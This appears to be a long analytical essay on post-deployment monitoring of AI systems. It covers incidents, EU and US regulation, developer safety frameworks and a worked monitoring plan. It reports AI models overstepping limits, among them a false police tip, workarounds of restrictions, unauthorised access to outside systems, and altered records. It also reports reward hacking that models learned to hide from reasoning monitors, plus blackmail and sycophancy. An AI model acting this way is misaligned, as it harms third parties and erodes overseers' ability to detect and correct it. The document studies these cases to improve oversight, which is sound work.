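"We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," Anthropic wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. If the company had committed beforehand to publishing one quality metric every week, measured on the live service, users could have checked this denial against a record instead of having to take it on trust, at least for a decline large enough to show up in the metric.

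### Actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

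The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making "destructive" submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions foresaw that the model might do harm on a live website and tried to list how, but the list did not cover a false witness statement unless "destructive" is read broadly.

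Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing local news, reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), says the police heard about it on 7 October. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and nine more to tell the police. The evidence had been in the logs since July, so earlier detection depended on a person or program reading them, and better data collection would not have helped.

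The company disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, reached data behind a fee or got around limits in its own web tool. Most involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Outsiders could check that condition much more easily if Anthropic stated a detection rate.

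More serious incidents had taken longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests that they had been told were simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed the model could have had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluation group METR, staff found another set with internet access that the search had missed. It included a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

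Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases is a useful test, although four cases don't prove much. A method that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so the search is unlikely to be that poor. A method that detects 80% would find all four about 41% of the time and still miss one incident in five. The test is also weaker because the people who designed the wider search already knew about the four cases.

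In a separate case, an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge with internet access deliberately on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

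### A measure that training spoiled

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT are an example of *Goodhart's law*, commonly paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 about monetary policy. Economists had observed a fairly steady relation between the amount of money in circulation and other economic quantities, but it broke down when governments tried to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money.

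A metric usually tracks what people care about only under ordinary conditions. If a shop trained its AI assistant to lower the refund error rate, the assistant could succeed by skipping the difficult refunds. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that stops the score from measuring what it was meant to measure.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

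Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the model's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that hacking rose by 26%, the same increase as in its traces in the solutions. A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have counted 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a modest apparent improvement, while the actual number rose from 100 to 126. Simply counting suspicious words would have shown a much larger apparent improvement.

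The run was not part of any production model, so it harmed no users. It was also small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google compared it with a similar run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is a much more likely cause than training in general.

OpenAI's paper had reported much the same result from a deliberate experiment. Light training against a monitor that read the agents' reasoning made them more capable and better aligned, but under stronger training pressure they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The essay *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* gives the resulting rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

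A developer may make a measure unreliable without ever training on it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, found that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its answer also removed the mention from its reasoning. Google could see what had happened because it could compare the model's words with another measure, the features of the solutions themselves.

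Some metrics remain useful after a developer trains on them. OpenAI trained its long-running model to improve on evaluations built from real incidents, and says that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. Those evaluations resembled the work the model later did, so scores were less likely to improve without behaviour improving too. A developer can find out whether better scores still go with safer behaviour only by checking live behaviour that the evaluations do not cover.

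### When fixed measures worked

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds in advance and requires stronger safeguards for a model that may have reached one. In May 2025, the company applied the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Mowshowitz welcomed this step in *Claude 4 You*. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it had. The plan therefore led to action before release and without any known harm, but nobody can say whether the safeguards prevented an attack.

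A threshold that a model does not reach is even harder to judge, because a dangerous model can also produce a reassuring result if the tests are insensitive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against preset levels in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google had earlier removed a number from its threshold for this kind of capability.

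Fixed checks have a clearer record with failures that someone has already identified. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations to look for models that had escaped their test environments or used mistakes in the set-up. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no escapes where the company's own sandbox tools were in use. The monitors found various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic also deployed a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If these checks had been in place in January, the company might have learned of its earliest incident the day it happened.

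Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet certain security criteria before returning to their earlier roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A fixed test can also help developers fix one problem but fail to detect others that remain. Researchers had earlier found that leading models would resort to blackmail in certain invented workplace scenarios. Anthropic has since made substantial progress on those scenarios, according to a post on its Alignment Science Blog. The post's new scenarios produced further misconduct, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. The blackmail results were accurate about blackmail but would have been misleading as a measure of good behaviour in general.

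### Which incidents become public

These cases don't show that metrics usually fail, because developers choose most of what they publish, and a failure that reached users makes a better story than an update that failed a test and was never released. Suppose a company's metrics stop 40 faulty updates in a year and miss five. If the company writes about one of the 40 and four of the five, its metrics will appear to have missed 80% of faulty updates, when they actually missed 5 of 45, or about 11%.

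Other pressures have the opposite effect. A company can't report a failure it never noticed, and it may not disclose one that only its own staff know about. Several of the incidents here were hard to hide. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, Claude's users had complained for weeks, and OpenAI's long-running model had posted its work in public. That model's results exposed what it had done. Mowshowitz worries that if it also got past restrictions for purposes that left no visible product, OpenAI might not know.

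A company that searches harder for incidents will also look worse, because it finds more of them. Anthropic found its fourth security incident because it was assembling records for an outsider, and a developer that never checked its logs would have had nothing to disclose. According to Fortune, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, a number that depends on how the company searches and what it considers concerning. Even a candid report can lack important details. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved in its October cases, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case as a result.

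Legal reporting duties can reduce a company's freedom to choose what it reports, but they can't make it detect more incidents. The UK institute's figure of nine runs in 43 is the closest thing here to a proper rate because it includes the total number of runs, but it applies only to one model in an unusual test with its safeguards off. The published cases are better evidence of how monitoring can fail than of how often it fails.

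| Incident | Checks in place | Who or what noticed | Time until noticed | What the developer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o, 2025 | Offline evaluations, A/B test, expert testers | Staff watching use and feedback | 3 days | Sycophancy evaluations; qualitative grounds for blocking a release |
| Degraded Claude answers, 2025 | Quality benchmarks | Users | Weeks; causes found after more than 5 | More sensitive tests, run on the live service |
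| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Tests for shorter tasks; controls on single actions | Monitored internal use | No date given | Tests built from the failures; a monitor of whole sequences |
| False police tip, 2026 | A list of forbidden actions | A search of Anthropic's logs | 72 days | Live web access off for internal evaluations |
| Earliest Claude break-in, 2026 | A supposedly offline test | Staff gathering records for METR | About 7 months | A far wider search |
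| Google's penalised reasoning, reported 2026 | Reading of the model's reasoning | Analysis of a past training run | Found in retrospect | A comparison run with the reasoning hidden from scoring |
| Claude Opus 4 threshold, 2025 | Preset capability threshold | Tests before release | Before release | ASL-3 safeguards |

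## What current rules and published AI plans commit to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly decided for themselves which incidents to describe and how much detail to give. Governments have begun to limit that freedom, and the developers have published safety frameworks that limit it a little further. One can compare these rules and frameworks by what they fix in advance, who sees them, and how their owners may change them. One can also compare them by whether they require anyone to look for failures that nobody has named, which few of them do much about.

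### The EU's duty to have a plan

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. The shop's assistant would probably fall outside this group, but an AI system that decided which of the shop's customers could pay in instalments might count as credit scoring.

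The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which gives the current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to base its monitoring on a written plan. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

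The article lets the provider choose the metrics, thresholds, schedule and actions. The data need only allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the authorities can demand but the provider need not publish. Customers and researchers therefore can't compare the results with the plan.

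Article 72 doesn't mention open search. The closest provision is in Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to use monitoring data to evaluate other risks that may arise. An inspector could reasonably read this as a duty to look beyond the known risks, but the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly providers must look.

### An optional template and later dates

The original Act told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

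That point is fair about a plan's content but weaker about its form. Auditors could compare hundreds of clinical trials with their registrations because every registry entry had a field for the primary outcome. A binding template could have required every provider to state its metrics, thresholds and actions in the same places while letting the provider choose them. Many companies may adopt the voluntary template anyway, since it will be the safest way to satisfy an inspector.

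The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the delay covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It can have little practical effect yet, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring should check. When those sections first take effect, providers will have had the guidance for three months.

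Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts at least one unit of a type of system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray tool may stay exempt for years. A product whose developer replaces the underlying language model every few months would presumably lose the exemption quickly, though that depends on what regulators consider a significant change.

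The amended Act is stronger on consequences. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order such a company to keep data, and can make binding any commitment the company offers during an investigation. A company that breaks a binding commitment faces fines, and possibly further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. This would count as accountability in Bovens's sense, because the office is a forum that can question the company and penalise it.

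### The EU code for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers large-scale dangers that the Act calls "systemic risks". The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need the chapter.

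A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before releasing a model. The framework must define levels of risk, the company's criteria for accepting them, and the safeguards each level requires. It must also state when the company expects its models to reach the next level and set trigger points for extra tests, such as an amount of training compute or a stage in expanding user access. This is a serious pre-commitment, although the company chooses its own criteria.

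The company may update the framework, but every version needs a number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The changelog's usefulness will depend on how detailed it is. Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks showed that a developer can publish an account of its changes and still leave out most of what a reader needs.

The code requires companies to continue monitoring after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named in the code: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is a form of required open search, but it covers only harm on a very large scale, so a fault that caused a hundred missing refunds a week would not qualify.

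The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. The count starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. The false police tip probably would not count as a serious incident. Even if it did, the deadline would have covered only the nine days after Anthropic found it, not the 72 days before.

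The code addresses part of this problem. It notes that the information leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns what happened, so it says companies should keep track of relevant information beforehand. But Anthropic had kept its logs, and nobody had read the relevant one. Article 72 requires active analysis, which comes closer to solving the problem of unread logs than a duty to keep records does.

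The AI Office sees much more than the public does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the code's provisions for published summaries of frameworks and model reports and its requirement for independent evaluators. The code requires those summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk, so companies have some room to withhold them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may also withdraw its signature at any time. It would still have to comply with the Act in some other way, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

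### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This requirement is a poor fit for AI, because developers may want to retrain their software whenever they have new data. So in 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

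Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might describe retraining the software on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol would specify the test images and require the new version to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs. The impact assessment would cover, among other things, whether improving results on new scanners could worsen them on old ones. The company can release the retrained version without asking the FDA again if it passes, but can't use the plan to release a version that finds only 93%.

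This is planned adaptation in law, with stricter conditions than any AI developer's own framework, because a regulator approves the rule for change before anyone uses it. But the plan covers only changes the company described. If doctors discover that the software mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, the plan may offer no way to fix the problem, and the company may need a new application. EU drug risk management plans are more flexible in this respect, because a company and its regulator can add a harm that neither foresaw.

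Few companies seem to use change control plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in the documents of only a minority of the AI devices the agency authorised in 2024.

The FDA also collects reports of harm from medical devices, which in principle allows an open search like the one for drugs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found them poorly suited to such a search. Many fields were empty, and the entries were often vague or wrong. The reports contained nothing about some of the most important risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients.

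### Where the 9% figure comes from

*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public summary documents of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 of the documents, or 9.0%, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". This is the source of the 9% figure in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, and it is slightly different from the share of AI health tools with a surveillance plan.

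The share of devices with a monitoring plan could be higher or lower than 9%, because having a plan is different from running a study. A manufacturer could check its error rate every week under a detailed plan without running anything that a reviewer would call a prospective study. Another could run a study without ever deciding what result would lead it to act. The reviewers also saw only public summaries, which may omit plans that companies gave the FDA.

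The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the share of documents that reported the race or ethnicity of patients or users, with 3.6% in its results section and 14.5% in its discussion. The count of 62 does match its percentage. The safest reading is that public documents rarely mention a study of how an AI device performs after release.

Newer research supports the same conclusion but doesn't update the figure. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34. Trials run before release would also count, so this is evidence of how little the devices have been studied in general, not of how many companies monitor them.

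### California and the White House

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

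This brings frameworks closer to clinical trials, where researchers should report and explain protocol changes. But nobody has to approve a developer's justification, which can come after the change has taken effect. Another provision, which may be more useful, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. It carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation and gives outsiders somewhere to report broken commitments.

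Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The individual reports are not public.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, and to report publicly on the models' capabilities and limitations. They also promised to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities after release, which allows some open search. But the commitments set no metrics or thresholds, so an outsider could rarely show that a company had broken one.

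| Document | What it fixes in advance | Who sees it | How it may change | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 plan | Whatever the provider puts in it | Authorities | The provider updates it | Not explicitly required |
| Framework under the EU code | Risk levels, criteria, trigger points for tests | AI Office; the public may get a summary | With a dated changelog that gives reasons | Required for systemic risks |
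| FDA change control plan | Permitted changes and the tests they must pass | FDA; the public may get a summary | With the FDA's permission | Not required |
| Framework under SB 53 | Approach to catastrophic risk | The public, with some redactions | With a justification within 30 days | Not explicitly required |

### What the developers' frameworks fix

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any law required it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities such as helping people make biological weapons. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets similar "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing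 one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began with the same approach, but its February 2026 version relies more on public safety goals and regular risk reports.

These frameworks are only distantly related to a monitoring plan. They mainly cover what a model could do if it were misused or out of control, which developers assess mostly with tests before release. None of the three limits how often a model may flatter users or falsely claim to have finished a task, so the 2025 GPT-4o update could fail badly in public without crossing any threshold in OpenAI's framework.

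All three plans are public, and each company can revise its own. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Critics objected that this removed a pre-release check on a risk that is hard to contain after release. The change was not outcome switching, because OpenAI announced it and gave a reason.

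Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had narrowed an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not mentioned the change in its list of revisions. This resembles outcome switching. Someone who relied on the list would have believed that the old commitment still held, and could have discovered the change only by comparing the two documents.

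In May 2025, about a week before it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The company no longer had to be able to stop employees from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if they already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

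The change was public, so it would count as reported by the standard Goldacre and colleagues applied to trials. The problem is its timing, because Anthropic presumably knew by then how its security compared with the old standard, much as a researcher who changes an outcome late in a trial may know how the patients are doing. The revision also made the commitment less severe by Lakens's test, since a company with weak protection against its own staff could now pass. Anthropic could have answered most of the objection by also stating whether it met the old standard.

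The February 2026 revision went further, dropping Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause training whenever it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The shop's running baseline had the same weakness because it rose along with the errors.

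Kaplan's argument is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and already had competitors. Anthropic openly withdrew a promised action rather than substituting one measure for another, so this wasn't outcome switching. It does show how little a unilateral commitment can bind a company once it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI's framework plans in advance how to adapt to the same pressure. It allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Readers at least know beforehand what might lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

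### What practitioners still lack

People who monitor AI systems have few standards to work from. For the NIST study of March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. (The study gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) They also collected 87 papers, starting from a few that NIST's experts suggested and following the citations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

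This method is good for learning what practitioners find difficult, but it can't measure how common each difficulty is. Following citations also tends to lead to authors who already read one another.

One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Without such standards, an auditor can check whether an organization followed its monitoring plan but has little basis for judging whether the plan was good. Other participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone has to act. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the study, offers no standard but invites comments on how NIST can best help.

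A binding template would be difficult to write. A participant in Rao and colleagues' study explained that every use case computed its metrics differently, which prevented the organisation from building shared monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. That is an argument for the EU's choice of guidance, which the Commission can revise more easily than a binding template.

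Participants asked whether the amount of monitoring should depend on a system's risk or on its particular use, and when an AI feature in a larger product becomes too minor to monitor separately. The AI Act sorts systems by risk. This saves effort but leaves out the shop's assistant, which could deprive a hundred customers a week of their refunds without being classed as high-risk.

Participants were also unsure how often to check. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one asked. Others wondered whether to measure at fixed intervals, after events such as a model update, or both. E-values can settle part of this, because they let a shop test after every refund without exceeding its limit on false alarms. The schedule then depends mainly on the cost of checking and how much harm the developer will tolerate between checks. Asking users more often may not help much. Participants expected people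 to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which makes the answers more useful for open search than for estimating a failure rate.

The study also raises the question of when monitoring may stop, for example once a developer has withdrawn a model or released a better one. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 72 requires monitoring for the system's lifetime. That is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One participant pointed out that they are "impossible to retract", so the developer can't decide when their use ends.

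## How a plan can combine fixed metrics with open search

Developers who want a plan with both fixed metrics and open search have no agreed standard to follow. They have to assemble their plan from proposals written for other purposes, such as testing models before release, judging driverless cars, protecting vulnerable users and tracking wildlife.

### Four proposals

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists what a tester should register before anyone decides on deployment, including harm categories, decision criteria, a sampling strategy and a target detectable rate, which is the lowest rate of harm the test should be able to reveal. Registering this rate stops a developer from presenting a small test with no failures as evidence against rare failures. A sample can also provide less information than its size suggests. If the shop's 1,000 sampled replies came from 100 conversations,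 ten from each, and replies in the same conversation were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), they would provide only as much information as about 530 independent replies.

A failure rate also needs a denominator. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should plan before release how to collect it, because usage data that nobody collected may be impossible to recover. Their example is driverless cars. The US road safety regulator collects crash reports, but these don't include how far the cars drove, so a company that doubles its fleet will probably report more crashes even if its cars have become safer. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract" that defines what is being measured, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how events are recorded and who may see the data. It is a position paper about one industry,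 and nobody has tried the contract.

With a better denominator, the shop would have caught part of the problem without any open search. If it had divided refund errors by the refunds it *owed* instead of those the assistant *issued*, the missing refunds would have counted as failures, and the reported error rate would have risen to 10.9% instead of falling to 1%.

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) apply ideas from drug safety to AI monitoring. They argue that developers test AI systems with a typical adult in mind and so miss harm to children, teenagers and old people. They propose continuously testing the system with simulated users who have different vulnerabilities, and having specialists such as child psychologists investigate what the simulations flag. They would then monitor live use by comparing each age group with its own baseline, because long sessions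 may be harmless in adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. One severe case can trigger escalation even when many mild cases would not.

Williams and Scurrell measure coverage as the share of their risk categories that have a test, a baseline and an escalation threshold. An auditor could check this easily, but a developer could reach 100% with poor tests. The categories were also chosen in advance, and Williams and Scurrell describe the psychology behind them as hypotheses that still need validation.

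Ecologists have the most experience with long-term monitoring plans. In 2009, David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed *adaptive monitoring*, in which a long-running programme may add new questions as long as it protects its existing data series. Those series are slow to replace because researchers often need 12 or more years of data to separate human influence from natural variation, according to *The Swedish monitoring of surface waters*.

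*Eight things you should never do in a monitoring program* (Lindenmayer, Woinarski and colleagues, 2022) warns against changing methods carelessly. Silicon levels in Lake Michigan appeared to change just when a different laboratory took over the analysis, and even court cases did not settle whether the lake had really changed. The paper recommends running the old and new methods side by side for a while before switching. Queensland does this with its record of land clearing, where it has added a newer series of satellite images while continuing to use the old one.

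### How much searching is worth paying for

Ecologists also disagree about open search. Lindenmayer and colleagues advise against starting any programme without clear questions or trying to monitor everything. A programme in Alberta was designed to record species from mites to mammals at 1,656 sites, but it had to shrink substantially. But they acknowledge an exception in Tasmania, where a roadside survey of mammals, begun for other reasons, confirmed that a contagious cancer was causing a widespread decline in Tasmanian devils.

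Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, built a model to decide how to divide a budget between targeted monitoring, which addresses a known question, and open surveillance. The expected benefit is

*R* × Pr(either programme answers the known question) − *f* × *C* × Pr(both miss the surprise),

where *R* is the value of answering the known question, *f* is the chance that an unforeseen problem arises, and *C* is what it costs if nobody notices. In an invented example about a threatened insect, with a budget of $100,000, the best split gives 57% to targeted monitoring and the rest to surveillance. With less than about $70,000, everything should go to targeted monitoring.

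Surveillance gets its 43% share in the example mostly because it also helps to answer the known question, so the figure doesn't justify generous open search. In the example, *f* × *C* comes to one insect colony, and neither programme has more than about a 5% chance of noticing the surprise. Noticing it is therefore worth at most about 0.1 colonies, out of a total benefit of more than seven. An AI developer can use the formula as a guide, but not the split from this example.

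Suppose the shop suffers an unforeseen failure like the missing refunds once every five years, on average. If 100 refunds of $40 each went missing every week for six months, customers would lose $104,000. If open search raises the chance of catching such a failure early from 20% to 60%, the search is worth 0.2 × $104,000 × 0.4, or about $8,300 a year. That pays for roughly five hours of reading a week at $30 an hour.

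The shop would have to guess most of these inputs. Wintle and colleagues think that organisations can use their own history to estimate how often surprises occur to within a factor of ten. With an error that large, the right budget could be anywhere from half an hour to fifty hours a week. Doing the calculation is mainly useful because it makes the shop state its guesses, which it can revise after a year of searching.

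### A worked plan for the shop

The plan below puts these parts together. All its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Rule | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed metrics | Twelve, each counted against the opportunities for failure | Checked monthly |
| Open search | An employee reads conversations with no list of faults | Five hours a week, about 200 conversations |
| Confirmation | The shop writes down the test first and uses conversations that nobody has read | 400 cases per signal |
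| Promotion | A confirmed problem becomes a fixed metric | From the next monthly check |
| Change log | Public and dated, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason | Old and new methods overlap for three months |
| Dropping a metric | Only after public notice | 60 days, with results published until the end |
| Urgent action | A named manager may restrict the assistant on a signal alone | Lapses after four weeks unless renewed with reasons |

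Twelve metrics checked monthly make 144 tests a year. If the shop runs each test at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it should expect about seven false alarms a year. If it runs each test at the 0.035% level instead, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 5%.

The stricter level makes the tests less sensitive. The shop owes about 4,300 refunds a month, so an error rate of 2% means about 87 wrong or missing refunds. At the 0.035% level, the alarm sounds at about 120 such errors. The alarm would catch a true error rate of 3% in roughly four months out of five, but a rate of 2.5% in only one month out of seven.

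The plan therefore uses both levels. A result that passes the 0.035% level triggers the plan's prescribed action, such as having staff approve refunds by hand. A result that passes only the 5% level counts as a signal, which the shop investigates as it would something the employee noticed. Seven false signals a year are manageable if each takes a day or two to check.

For the open search, the employee draws half the conversations at random and half from customers who wrote again within a week. The second group helps the employee find false confirmations, which look normal in the original conversation. The better refund metric would reveal missing refunds, but not addresses that the assistant claimed to have changed but didn't. Customers whose parcels went to the old address would write back.

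Suppose the employee finds six of them in the second week of March. The manager can immediately require customers to confirm address changes on a separate screen. This makes the suspicion harder to confirm, because later conversations no longer show how the assistant behaved before the new requirement. But the confirmation sample only has to be new to the people who raised the suspicion, so the shop can draw 400 stored conversations from early March that nobody has read, leave out the customers who complained, and compare each claim with the order system.

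If the shop expects up to 20 signals a year, it can test each at 0.25% and keep the yearly chance of a false finding at about 5%. For the address changes, this raises the threshold from nine false claims in 400 to twelve. If the assistant makes false claims in 5% of cases, the shop still has about a 98% chance of finding at least twelve, so the stricter threshold makes it only slightly more likely to miss the problem.

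Once the problem is confirmed, the shop adds the rate of false claims as its thirteenth metric. Nine more monthly tests, each with a 0.035% chance of a false alarm, add about 0.3 percentage points to that year's risk of a false alarm, which the shop notes in the log. It can also compute the metric for earlier months from stored conversations to see whether the problem began with the March update. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording the model version, tools and memory settings in use at each failure, so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after a fix.

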